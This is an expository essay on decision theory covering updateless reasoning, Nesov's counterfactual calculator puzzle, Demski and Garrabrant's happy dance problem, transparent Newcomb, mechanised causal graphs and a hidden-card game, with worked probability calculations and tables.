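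Nesov objected, correctly for his own protocol, that probabilities updated on "even" don't belong in the calculation for the sheets where the display is "odd". If Q is odd, Omega writes the agent's instruction on 99% of the sheets, however rarely an agent in such worlds sees "even", so there is no reason to discount those worlds by the 1% chance of that reading. Updating on the shared fact alone also failed in the painting case when Omega used a random verdict. Here it makes the agent indifferent between a policy that is right 99% of the time and one that is right half the time.

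Another commenter considered treating Omega's "odd" as a second observation. Someone who typed in the formula twice and got "even" and then "odd" would again give each answer a 50% probability, and could toss a coin. He tentatively rejected this because a counterfactual reading isn't extra evidence. The "odd" reading would be extra evidence if Omega really ran the calculator again on the same Q and asked for an instruction only when the second reading was "odd". The table compares this rerun with the two earlier protocols.

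| What Omega does | Prior weight in favour of "even" | Prior weight in favour of "odd" | Best instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes in every world displaying "odd" | 0.005 | 0.495 | "odd" |
| Copies a world displaying "even" and alters the display | 0.495 | 0.005 | "even" |
| Runs the calculator again and gets "odd" after "even" | 0.00495 | 0.00495 | Either |

### Holding an observation fixed

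The commenter who proposed U_replace also objected that Nesov treated the reading "even" as a fixed part of the problem and then declined to update on it. That combination can go wrong, and the commenter gave an example. An urn is equally likely to contain 90% red balls and 10% blue ones or the reverse. The agent draws a red ball, puts it back, and considers a bet that pays 1 if the next ball is red and loses 2 if it is blue.

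An agent that takes as given that the first ball was red, but still uses the prior for the next draw, values the bet at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 and refuses. But the next ball has the same colour as the first with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the bet is worth 0.82 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.46. A proper updateless calculation also gives 0.46. It evaluates the policy of betting on whichever colour came up first, including the cases where that colour was blue.

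Nesov replied that any thought experiment has to limit the possibilities it considers, or the agent would need to calculate over every thought experiment at once. He argued that leaving something out is harmless if the agent's choice has no relevant effect on it.

His answer to the calculator puzzle also holds if the reading becomes a full part of the agent's input. Suppose Omega treats both readings alike, writing on every sheet what the agent would have instructed after seeing the opposite display. An agent that always asks for its own reading now gets the opposite of the display written on every sheet, so only 1% of the sheets are right. An agent that always asks for the opposite of its own reading gets 99% right. The disagreement over U_replace therefore came from the assumption that Omega picks its world at random, not from fixing the reading at "even".

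### Proofs and displays

Nesov designed the puzzle to compare *observational knowledge*, which comes from looking at a calculator's display, with *logical knowledge*, which comes from reasoning, for instance by proving a theorem. He wanted to know why observational knowledge serves the agent well in its own situation but fails when the agent uses it to give instructions for another, and whether logical knowledge can fail in the same way. He acknowledged that the updateless calculation gives a safe answer but doesn't explain the strong sense that, after looking at the display, one knows the result.

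A commenter asked whether the mathematics was essential, and suggested a version with a coin in a sealed box and a scanner that is usually right about how the coin landed. Nesov agreed that the two versions are alike. He had chosen a formula because people usually assume that logical knowledge about formulas holds everywhere, and he wanted to test that assumption.

Nesov then proposed a harder case. In the actual situation, the agent works out the parity of Q by a method that is wrong once in a trillion times. In the situation Omega asks about, the agent has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it shows the opposite answer. He said that the updateless agent should still go with the old calculator's answer.

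He gave no prior for this, but we can check the claim with a simple one. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the reliable method or the old calculator. The agent has the reliable method, which gives "even", and Omega will write the agent's instruction in every world where the agent has the calculator and the display reads "odd". Those worlds have a total probability of 0.25, made up of 0.225 where Q is odd and 0.025 where Q is even, so the instruction "odd" is right 90% of the time. The reliable method's one-in-a-trillion error rate doesn't enter the calculation.

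This is much harder to accept than the original answer. An agent that had seen both results for the same Q would put the odds at about 111 billion to one in favour of "even", since the old calculator's reading only divides odds of a trillion to one by nine.

Those odds become the relevant ones under a different rule, where Omega works out what the reliable method would have given in each world with the old calculator and uses the agent's instruction for that result. If Q is odd, the reliable method almost always gives "odd", and Omega then doesn't use the instruction for "even". That instruction applies in worlds with a probability of about 0.025 where Q is even and about 0.225 trillionths where Q is odd, so the agent should say "even". A policy of always asking for the reliable method's result would correct nearly every mistake the old calculator makes.

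Nesov concluded from his version that "knowledge seems to apply only to the event that produced it". He extended this to proofs in a variant he named Counterfactual Proof. The agent has proved that Q is even, but no one can be absolutely certain that a proof contains no mistake. So when the agent gives instructions for the situation with the old calculator, it should trust the calculator over its proof.

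The arithmetic supports his claim for the protocol he had in mind, because the reliability of the proof drops out of the calculation, just as the reliability of the other method did. But his conclusion is too broad for knowledge in general. A proof that Q is even counts as evidence in other branches if Omega copies the agent's own world, or if it uses the instruction only where the agent would have found that same proof. The proof no longer counts as evidence there when Omega also uses the instruction in worlds where Q is odd and a careful agent would have proved it odd.

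The same holds even for a perfect proof, as long as Omega can consult the agent's policy on inputs the agent would never receive. If Q is odd, there is no correct proof that it is even. But if the agent is a computer program, Omega can give it a false proof as input and see what it does. The program's instruction for "I have found a proof that Q is even" would then be written on sheets in worlds where no such proof exists, and "odd" would still be the better instruction.

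An agent can also use a proof earlier, when it calculates the values of its policies. If Q is 2 + 2, an agent that can do the sum gives probability zero to Q being odd before it looks at any calculator. This eliminates every world in the table where Q is odd, so "even" is the right instruction under every protocol. The effect of a proof therefore depends on whether the agent already uses the result when it compares policies or receives it later as one of the inputs its policy covers, and the same theorem can be used in either way.

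The commenter who worked with UDT 1.1 came close to this distinction. He doubted that logical knowledge was a separate kind of knowledge, because someone working out 2 + 2 relies on a brain that can also make mistakes. If a counterpart's brain had given a different answer, he would want the counterpart's sheet to match that answer. But he noted that the agent simply carries out its expected utility calculation instead of treating it as another uncertain reading. Nesov answered that even an agent reasoning about its own unreliability must have some procedure that it simply carries out, and that logic belongs there.

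In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter preferred a simpler rule, under which the agent updates on the results of its own computations but not on observations. He argued that such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. He accepted that it would lose money in versions of counterfactual mugging where a mathematical fact replaces the coin. In Counterfactual Proof, the agent would tell Omega to write "even" and be right on 10% of the affected sheets, when it could have been right on 90%.

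The rule also needs a way to tell computations from observations, which is hard to do in the calculator case. Typing Q into a machine and reading the display is an observation, but the machine is doing a calculation that the agent could in principle have done itself. Another commenter argued that the two kinds of knowledge are limiting cases of each other, since people learn mathematical facts from their own reasoning, from displays or from publications, and all of these can contain errors.

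### Fixing the display severs its link to the parity

A different objection comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causal models. In such a model, Q's parity affects the reading, but the reading does not affect Q. To work out what would happen if the display read "odd", one intervenes to set the display to "odd" and removes the influence of its usual causes. A commenter pointed out that this cuts the connection between the display and Q. The reading then gives the agent no evidence about Q's parity, so the calculator's 99% accuracy no longer supports the instruction "odd".

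What the agent should believe about Q then depends on whether it observed anything before the intervention. *11.5 Counterfactual Reasoning*, a textbook section on causal models, distinguishes intervening and then observing from observing and then intervening. It classes the second as counterfactual reasoning when the intervention differs from what actually happened. In its example, from Pearl, each shooter in a firing squad can think that the prisoner would have died even without his shot. The shooter knows that the captain gave the order, holds that fact fixed when he imagines not firing, and concludes that the others would have shot anyway.

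The same steps apply to the calculator. The agent sees "even" and becomes 99% sure that Q is even. It then imagines the display reading "odd" and leaves Q alone, because the display doesn't cause the parity. Q is still even with probability 0.99. There are therefore three candidates for the probability that Q is even when the display reads "odd":

| Procedure | Probability that Q is even |
|---|---|
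| Start from the prior and condition on "odd" | 0.01 |
| Start from the prior and set the display to "odd" | 0.5 |
| Condition on "even", then set the display to "odd" | 0.99 |

The commenter who raised the objection tentatively argued for the middle figure. But the agent has seen a reading, so Pearl's method for counterfactuals gives the last figure. That is also the intuitive answer, and it is correct when Omega alters a copy.

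The same commenter held that whether the connection is severed depends on the direction of causation. If the calculator were replaced by a second formula, R, where Q and R are a pair from a class whose parities agree 90% of the time, neither formula would cause the other's parity. On his view, the connection would then run both ways, so supposing R to be odd would still be evidence about Q, whereas setting the calculator's display to "odd" would not.

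Nesov found Pearl's counterfactuals unhelpful here. He thought two facts should count as independent only if neither can be inferred from the other, and that a missing or severed causal arrow doesn't guarantee this. The worry is reasonable for mathematical facts, which don't have causes in the usual sense. But he conceded that the puzzle also cast doubt on his own account of logical connections.

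He answers the causal objection more directly in his clarification of the puzzle. Omega writes in all the worlds where the calculator shows "odd". Nobody has interfered with the display in those worlds, so it shows "odd" for the ordinary reason, which is usually that Q is odd.

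## Whether choosing a policy is evidence about which branch occurs

In the painting bargain and the calculator puzzle, a coin toss or a random calculator fault determined which branch occurred. The agent's policy had no bearing on that and changed only what the agent got in each branch, so the agent could use the same prior probabilities to evaluate every policy. In other problems, the policy affects what the agent will observe or is evidence about it. An updateless agent then needs the probability of each branch given each policy, and it is hard to say where those probabilities come from.

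Demski describes the difficulty in *The Happy Dance Problem* (2017) and credits the ideas mainly to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. At the time, researchers were trying to extend updateless reasoning to uncertainty about mathematics, and assumed that UDT already handled ordinary uncertainty about the world. Demski uses a small example to show that UDT's treatment of ordinary uncertainty was also incomplete.

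### The happy dance

An agent has some chance of getting a pile of money. If it gets the money, it can choose whether to do a happy dance. It would rather not, because it finds dancing embarrassing.

| Outcome | Prior probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | $0 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| Money, dance | 0.4 | $900 |

The agent thinks it will probably dance if the money comes, but nothing in the story makes the money depend on the dancing. As with the umbrella, the agent should be able to consider each observation separately. Once it has the money, $1,000 is better than $900, so it shouldn't dance. An updateless agent should agree with an updating one here.

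To get this answer from ex ante values, the agent needs the probability of each outcome given each policy. One could add a variable for the policy and write those probabilities in. Demski calls this cheating, because whoever fills in the numbers must already know how to condition on a policy. He suspects this habit kept people from noticing the problem. The umbrella calculation used the same shortcut by assuming one prior for all four policies.

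Suppose instead that the agent has only the three probabilities in the table. It might try to represent the policy of dancing by the *material conditional* "if money, then dance", which is false only when the money comes and the agent doesn't dance. Conditioning on this statement rules out that outcome and divides the other two probabilities by 0.9. The probability of money and a dance becomes 0.444, so the policy seems to be worth $400.

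The statement "if money, then no dance" rules out the outcome "money, dance" instead. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.6, and the probability of money without a dance becomes 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167. Not dancing therefore seems worth only $166.66, so the agent decides to dance.

Dancing still makes the money worth $100 less. Its whole advantage comes from the probability of getting any money, which falls from 0.5 to 0.444 if the agent conditions on dancing and to 0.167 if it conditions on not dancing. Conditioning on either one rules out only worlds with money, but conditioning on not dancing rules out more of them because the agent expected to dance. The agent therefore treats refusing to dance as evidence against getting the money, although the two are unrelated.

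The calculation also counts the worlds without money twice. Both conditionals are true in all of those worlds, whatever the agent is disposed to do, so the sum for each policy includes the full 0.5. If the policies were genuine alternatives, the agent would follow one or the other in each of those worlds.

The result depends on how strongly the agent expects to dance. Let d be the probability that it dances if the money comes, and keep the probability of money at one half. Under this method, dancing is worth 900d/(1 + d) and not dancing is worth 1,000(1 − d)/(2 − d), so dancing has the higher value when d is above about 0.54. (The formulas and the threshold are additions to Demski's example.) The agent's expectation that it will dance can therefore give it a reason to dance.

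### Conditioning on conditionals

Garrabrant had already proposed another way to condition on a policy, called *conditioning on conditionals*. The agent finds the probability distribution Q closest to its prior P that satisfies Q(a | o) = 1, meaning that it certainly takes action a if it observes o. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility under Q.

He measures closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

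D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log [P(i)/Q(i)],

where i runs over the possible outcomes. The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same, and becomes large if Q gives a very low probability to something that P treats as likely. It isn't symmetric, so D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) are usually different. It is also infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P allows, as the constraint requires for any action the agent had thought possible and now rules out. So the agent has to approach the constraint gradually, and the answer depends on how it does so.

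Garrabrant illustrates this with two observations, o₁ and o₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Each of the four combinations has a prior probability of 1/4. The agent wants to condition on taking a₁ if it observes o₁, and Garrabrant compares three ways to do this.

| Quantity to minimise | Constraint | Resulting probability of o₁ |
|---|---|---|
| D(Q‖P) | The probability of a₁ given o₁ is 1 | 1/3 |
| D(P‖Q) | The probability of a₁ given o₁ is x, and x approaches 1 | 1/2 |
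| D(P‖Q) | The probability of o₁ with a₂ is x, and x approaches 0 | 1/3 |

In the two methods that yield 1/3, the agent sets the probability of the cell "o₁ with a₂" to zero and divides the probability it had equally among the other three cells. This is the same as conditioning on the material conditional, and it makes o₁ less likely, just as it made the money less likely.

To see why the remaining method keeps o₁ at 1/2, let t be the new probability of o₁. Minimising D(P‖Q) then means maximising

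½ log t + ½ log(1 − t) + ¼ log x + ¼ log(1 − x).

The terms with t are separate from the terms with x, so the maximum is at t = 1/2 whatever x is. The agent can therefore push x towards 1 without changing the probability of the observation. The result gives probability 1/2 to o₁ with a₁ and 1/4 to each combination with o₂.

Garrabrant favours this method because choosing an action shouldn't change the probability of o₁. All three methods agree with ordinary conditioning when the agent learns an ordinary event, so that agreement is no reason to prefer one over another.

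In the dance problem, his method leaves the probability of money at 0.5 and sets the probability of dancing, given money, to one if the policy is to dance and zero if it is not. Dancing is then worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 and not dancing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, so the method correctly favors not dancing.

Philosophers and computer scientists met a similar puzzle earlier in Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem. Judy, a soldier, is lost in a region divided into Red and Blue territory, each split between a headquarters area and a second company's area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Headquarters then tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are, for example, 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area. A standard rule, minimum relative entropy, has her minimise D(Q‖P). *Updating Probabilities* (2014) explains that this raises her probability of being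 in Blue territory above 1/2, although the message was only about Red. At odds of 3 to 1 it rises to about 0.53, and as the odds approach certainty it approaches 2/3. That limit is the same as Garrabrant's example, with Red as o₁.

Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, argue that Judy can get the intuitive answer by ordinary conditioning if her set of possibilities is expanded to include the messages headquarters might send as well as where she is. If she then conditions on receiving this message, each Blue area stays at 1/4. This suggests instead that the fault in the dance problem lies in the list of outcomes, not in the rule for revising their probabilities.

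### A box the agent can see into

Under conditioning on conditionals, the choice of policy never changes the probability of an observation. This is correct in the dance example, but wrong when a predictor determines the observation based on the policy.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor, called Omega, puts $1 million in the closed box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full.

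MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, calculate the average payoff of the two policies. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the large one full finds it empty 99% of the time and gets $1,000. In the other 1% of cases it gets $1,001,000, so its average is $11,000. An agent that would take only the large box when it is full, but takes the $1,000 when it is empty, averages $990,010.

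Conditioning on conditionals leads to the opposite choice. Let f be the prior probability that the large box is full. The method holds f fixed across policies, so taking only the large box when it is full contributes f × $1,000,000 to the ex ante value, while taking both boxes contributes f × $1,001,000. The agent therefore takes both, however accurate Omega's predictions are.

Garrabrant suggested that the agent might condition on the policy for every instance of itself at once, including the one Omega imagines. The imagined agent's choice could then change the probability of what the real agent sees. But he found this unsatisfying, because the agent would need to know in advance where all its copies are.

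The formula for ex ante value can handle the transparent boxes if we describe the states differently. In one state, which has probability 0.99, Omega predicts correctly, and in the other, which has probability 0.01, Omega predicts wrongly. The policy doesn't affect these probabilities, and the state and the policy together determine whether the box is full. Updating goes wrong here because the policy helps to determine what the agent observes, while the earlier proof that updating finds the best policy relies on the assumption that the state alone determines this.

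Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Schwarz in *On Functional Decision Theory*, reject taking one box. Schwarz argues that taking both is rational because the agent can see what the boxes contain and is certain to get $1,000 more. He grants that people who irrationally take one box mostly end up richer. As in counterfactual mugging, the dispute is about whether to judge a choice by the prior or by what the agent knows when it chooses. But even someone who sides with Schwarz can agree on which policy has the higher ex ante value, and conditioning on conditionals ranks the two policies incorrectly.

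### One set of probabilities for two problems

Demski points out that the probabilities of observations and actions aren't enough to distinguish a problem like the happy dance from one like the transparent boxes. We can show this with his numbers.

Suppose Omega now controls the money. It predicts whether the agent would dance on getting the money, and it is right 80% of the time about either kind of agent. It leaves the money if it predicts a dance. The agent starts out thinking that it is equally likely to be disposed to dance or not. The probability of money and a dance is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the probability of money without a dance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the probability of no money is 0.5. (Omega's version of the dance is an addition to Demski's problem.)

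The probabilities are the same as in the original problem. But in Omega's version, a policy of dancing brings the money 80% of the time and is worth $720, while a policy of not dancing brings it 20% of the time and is worth $200. The agent should dance in Omega's version but not in the original. A rule that uses only the three probabilities and the utilities must give the same answer in both problems, so it must be wrong in one of them. The material conditional happens to give the right answer for Omega's version, though with the wrong values, and conditioning on conditionals gives the right answer for the original.

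Demski and Garrabrant respond by adding observation counterfactuals to the possibilities. Demski writes M □→ H for "if the agent were to observe the money, it would dance", and he takes this to describe what the agent's program does on that input. Unlike the material conditional, M □→ H isn't automatically true when no money comes, because the agent may still have a program that wouldn't make it dance. The only link he assumes between M □→ H and behaviour is that the agent dances if M □→ H is true and the money comes.

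This splits the outcome "no money" in two, and the two problems split it differently.

| World | Prior if chance brings the money | Prior if Omega brings it |
|---|---|---|
| Money, agent would dance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Money, agent would not dance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No money, agent would have danced | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No money, agent would not have danced | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The agent can now condition on its policy in the ordinary way. In the original problem, conditioning on "would dance" leaves two worlds of probability 0.4 each, so the probability of money stays at one half. Conditioning on "would not dance" leaves two worlds of probability 0.1 each, which again gives one half. Dancing is therefore worth $450 and not dancing $500. In the version where Omega brings the money, the same procedure gives probabilities of money of 0.8 for dancing and 0.2 for not dancing, with values of $720 and $200.

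So a policy can be evidence about which branch occurs, depending on the probabilities in the bottom two rows. Records of what agents observed and did would not reveal these probabilities, because in those worlds nobody saw the money or had a chance to dance. Demski admits that it is unclear where the agent's beliefs about this correlation come from, and describes observation counterfactuals as almost as mysterious as simply writing down the probability of everything given each policy. But they narrow the question to how the program's response to one input is related to what happens elsewhere, and in the dance problem it is reasonable to think the two are independent.

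In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), Demski suggests that an agent might learn such facts by running its own program on observations it hasn't made and recording what the program does. To find out how these responses are related to the boxes, it could compare the rounds in which it would have taken both boxes with those in which it would have taken one.

With a perfect predictor, an agent that learns only from the results of its actual choices sees a full box only in rounds when it goes on to take just that box. It therefore never finds out what would happen if it saw a full box and took both, and may believe anything about that case. Demski shows that the agent's designer could make it take either one box or two by choosing its initial beliefs about that case.

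Demski hadn't turned the suggestion into a working algorithm, and he later added a note that he no longer endorses the post's general direction, though he stands by most of its specific observations. The method also needs many rounds of the same game, so an agent that meets Omega only once has to get the correlation from its prior. Demski also considers a different solution, in which the agent allows that it may be inside Omega's simulation, so its decision depends partly on its beliefs about where it is.

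### An agent that knows what it will do

A commenter on *The Happy Dance Problem* questioned how an updateless agent's prior could assign a probability of 0.4 to getting the money and dancing, since such an agent would presumably never dance. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem, and had earlier used a similar argument to dismiss a different thought experiment.

He first replied that the earlier argument was about agents that learn. Such agents should end up with accurate beliefs about their own behaviour, but an updateless agent keeps its original prior and so can't learn in this way. This reply didn't satisfy him, because choosing badly due to wrong beliefs about oneself seems a particularly damning failure. One might build the prior to prevent this, for example with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

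He next replied that the material conditional fails even if the agent has accurate self-knowledge. If the agent is certain that it will dance, all the worlds with money are worlds with dancing. Conditioning on "if money, then no dance" eliminates them all, so not dancing seems to be worth nothing, while dancing is worth $450. The agent therefore dances, as it expected. If it is certain that it won't dance, not dancing is worth $500 and dancing seems to be worth nothing, so it doesn't dance, again as it expected. Demski calls these two cases *fixed points* because in each, expecting the behaviour leads the agent to do it.

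One objection is that the agent, or whoever designs it, could pick the better fixed point. Demski answers that picking between fixed points already means asking what would happen under each policy, using something other than the original probabilities. The agent would then be using a new kind of counterfactual, which is the conclusion he was arguing for.

Picking the best fixed point gives the agent some control over a predictor that consults the same reflective oracle. But if a predictor works out the oracle's answers for itself in a slightly different way, the agent's choice of fixed point could be misleading about what that predictor will do. Demski concluded that the issue was too complicated for a simple correction to his post. He also allowed that an agent perhaps shouldn't have probabilities for its own actions at all, in which case the argument starts from a mistake.

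The objection weakens the dance problem as a description of how a competent agent would go wrong, but the probabilities are still ambiguous. Suppose the agent is certain it will dance, and the prior gives probability 0.5 to money with a dance and 0.5 to no money. This fits a world in which chance brings the money to anyone half the time, and also one in which Omega leaves it for half of all dancers and a tenth of non-dancers. Dancing is worth $450 in both worlds, but not dancing is worth $500 in the first and $100 in the second. (These numbers too are additions to Demski's.) Perfect self-knowledge leaves the agent worse off in one respect, because the agent gives the alternative policy a probability of zero and so can't condition on it.

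### Drawing the policy into the graph

MacDermott and colleagues represent the policy as a separate node in a causal model. A causal model is a diagram with a node for each variable, such as the prediction, the decision and the payoff, and arrows for causal influence. In their *mechanised* graphs, each of these nodes has a second node attached, which represents the mechanism that sets the variable's value given whatever influences it. The decision's mechanism is the agent's *decision rule*, which in these problems is the same as its policy.

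In the graph of the transparent boxes, one arrow goes from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, and another goes from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the result. In a graph of the happy dance, the decision rule would have an arrow to the dance but no path to the money. The graphs therefore include information that was missing from the three probabilities.

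Let D be the decision, R the decision rule and o the observation. An updating evidential agent maximises E[U | D, o], and an updating causal agent maximises E[U | do(D), o], where "do" marks an intervention in Pearl's sense. Their updateless versions maximise E[U | R] and E[U | do(R)], without conditioning on o.

An updateless agent in this framework must choose a rule rather than a single act, and must do so without conditioning on what it observes. If it compares rules but conditions on seeing that the large box is full, the box is full under either rule. Taking both boxes then yields $1,001,000 and taking only the large one yields $1,000,000, so the agent takes both, just as it would if it compared acts. If it doesn't condition on the observation but compares single acts, it can't consider the plan of taking only the large box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty.

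*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) proves a related result for causal agents that act many times and condition on everything that has happened so far. At each step, such an agent can evaluate an intervention on its next action alone or on all its remaining actions, and the two resulting theories are equivalent. Planning the rest of its policy therefore doesn't make a causal agent updateless if it still conditions on the past.

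The graphs also help to show when a problem with a visible prediction makes sense. Suppose Omega fills the large box if and only if the agent will take only that box. If the agent plans to take only the large box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full, every prediction will be wrong, so no accurate predictor could exist for this agent. The graph would contain a cycle, because the prediction would influence the decision and the decision would determine the prediction. The cycle disappears if Omega instead predicts how the agent would respond to seeing a full box, because that response is part of the agent's decision rule, which does not depend on what Omega puts in the box.

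An agent still needs some way to learn the correlations, and MacDermott and colleagues discuss how it could. For updateless CDT, one could in principle assign decision rules to similar agents at random and record how they fare. For updateless EDT, observing agents and the rules they follow would be enough. This is a better answer than Demski had in 2017, but it assumes that there are other agents similar enough to learn from, and that an observer can tell what rule an agent has, including how the agent would have responded to things it never saw.

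### Updateless EDT and updateless CDT

An agent that chooses its policy without updating can still count either everything the policy is evidence of or only what the policy causes. Both versions take only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, because in this graph the policy causes the prediction and is also evidence of it. They differ when the policy is evidence of something it doesn't cause.

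One such case is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin that runs the same source code. The graph has an arrow from the source code to each player's rule, but none between the rules. An updateless causal agent that intervenes on its own rule leaves the twin's unchanged, so it defects. An updateless evidential agent takes its own rule as a sign of the twin's and cooperates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT), in which an agent chooses how it would like every instance of its decision procedure to behave. In a comparison of six theories, MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as an updateless causal theory with a different notion of cause, under which changing the program's output changes it for both twins.

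| Theory | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Take both | Defect |
| FDT with updating | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Take one | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Take one | Defect |
| FDT | Take one | Cooperate |

People use "updateless CDT" to mean different things. In the comments on *The Happy Dance Problem*, Demski suggests that such an agent would change the probabilities of its actions given what it observes and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. This amounts to conditioning on conditionals, so the agent takes both transparent boxes. Another commenter replies that the agent's choice depends on which nodes it counts as under its control. If Omega fully simulates the agent, and the agent counts the simulation's choice as its own, it takes one box. If the agent counts nothing inside Omega as under its control,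 it takes both boxes even when the large box is closed. In the mechanised graph, the arrow from the decision rule to the prediction settles this question, so the two accounts differ more in the model than in how they use it.

FDT's arrows are harder to justify, because no one has said how an agent could discover by experiment what would happen if its program, as an abstract object, gave a different output. Updateless EDT needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. To them, the two theories seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

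In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. A causal agent that enjoys smoking will smoke, but an evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Demski explains that the problem is ill-posed because it assumes people with the lesion smoke more often, but none of them would smoke if they were all evidential agents who had thought it through.

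He tries to repair it with an example about robots. Half like smoking and value it at +10, and the rest value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and all the robots value being destroyed at −100. Each robot compares actions using its own utility function, but the part of it that holds beliefs can't look at that function, so a robot can only infer its type from what it does.

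A causal smoke-lover thinks it has a 50% chance of being destroyed whether or not it smokes. It values smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. An evidential smoke-lover treats smoking as a sign that the hunter is after it. If smokers are destroyed with probability x, smoking is worth 10 − 100x. If smoking is rare, abstaining is worth about −50, so the robot abstains whenever x is above 0.6.

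If smoke-lovers smoked freely and the other robots hardly at all, x would be close to 1. Demski supposes that all the robots occasionally try each action at random, and he finds that the smoke-lovers end up smoking only slightly more often than they would from these random trials alone. With these payoffs, they would smoke about one and a half times as often as the other robots. They give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news, much as the agent with the money danced to avoid it. Demski argues that choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because there is no earlier point of view from which the evidence would disappear. He thinks this case really does require CDT.

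A commenter replied with a version that seems to favour EDT. In it, a smoke-lover that smokes gets +10 if the hunter is going to destroy it and −90 if not. Abstaining gives 0, and the other type of robot never wants to smoke. A causal smoke-lover calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers smoke, so if it smokes it is sure to be destroyed. It therefore smokes and gets +10. The commenter thinks the problem is that the robots' calculations use a smoke-lover's utilities even for the possibility that the robot is the other type. Someone else answered that the causal robot is right, given what it knows.

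The robots are weak evidence for either theory. Demski calls them a bad design and says that his conclusion may depend on the particular kind of ignorance he gave them. He also mentions the idea that EDT and CDT coincide for an ideal agent that can condition on everything that goes into its decision. This would explain why the theories differ for the robots, which can't condition on their own utilities. CDT makes up for this by ignoring what the robots' actions would reveal about those utilities.

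*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes a disagreement that can arise without such a strange agent. Two agents, one causal and one evidential, each decide to become updateless from now on. Omega then offers them a counterfactual mugging and says it made its prediction before they changed. The formerly causal agent refuses to pay, because its decision to become updateless can't have caused an earlier prediction. The formerly evidential agent can still justify paying, because that decision is evidence of what Omega predicted. The formerly causal agent treats the prediction as something it can't affect, like the hunter's list, although the prediction was about how this agent would choose and the list records only what a robot likes.

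## What hiding one card reveals about the other

In the problems so far, the agent's policy affected other branches because Omega or the neighbour with the gift looked it up. The same kind of influence can arise in an ordinary card game because one player has to interpret another's silence. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such a game in a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about.

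Alice randomly receives a high or low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

Bob does best by reporting his true belief. If he believes the card is high with probability b, his expected loss is (1 − b)p² + b(1 − p)², which is smallest when p = b. Alice wants p to be as low as possible. They play only once. Bob is in the next room, so he can't read Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

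Suppose Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best result she can get. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high.

### The cost of giving Bob information

Alice has two possible cards and two possible actions, so she has four policies. Demski and Garrabrant compare never showing the card, which costs her 25 cents on average, with showing it when it is low, which costs 50 cents. This section includes the other two policies for completeness.

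| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

If Alice never shows her card, Bob learns nothing from her silence, so he says ½ and she loses ¼ of a dollar. Under any of the other policies, he can always tell which card she has.

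Policies in between do no better than hiding. The calculations from here on are additions to the published game. If Bob knows Alice's policy, his estimates average ½, because on average they match how often the card is high. The average of p² is therefore ¼ plus the variance of p. Any information that Alice's behaviour gives Bob makes his estimate vary, which increases her average loss. For example, if she tosses a coin to decide whether to show a low card, Bob says ⅔ when she is silent, and she loses about 33 cents on average.

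Bob's average loss is 50 cents minus Alice's, so he gains exactly what she loses when he learns more about her card.

### How Bob interprets silence

Suppose Alice never shows a high card and shows a low card with probability s. By Bayes' rule, Bob's estimate after silence is

P(high | silence) = ½ / [½ + ½(1 − s)] = 1/(2 − s).

The only part of Alice's policy in this formula is s, which describes what she does with a low card but also determines how much she loses with a high one. Silence reveals nothing about the card if s is 0 and proves that the card is high if s is 1. Alice therefore can't choose her action for each card separately, whereas the umbrella owner could choose separately for each forecast.

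Alice learns nothing new about the stakes in the other branch from her own card, because the rules already specify what she would lose with a high card for any estimate Bob might give. In the painting case, by contrast, the agent learned something new from the appraiser's verdict about the prize it would have won on heads. In the card game, Bob receives the evidence, and Alice must decide how much her policy should let him learn.

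This kind of dependence is common in games with hidden information. *Counterintuitive Counterfactual Strategies* (2014) explains that working backwards through the tree of possible moves can, in principle, solve chess but not poker, because in poker the best play in one part of the tree depends on what the player would have done in another.

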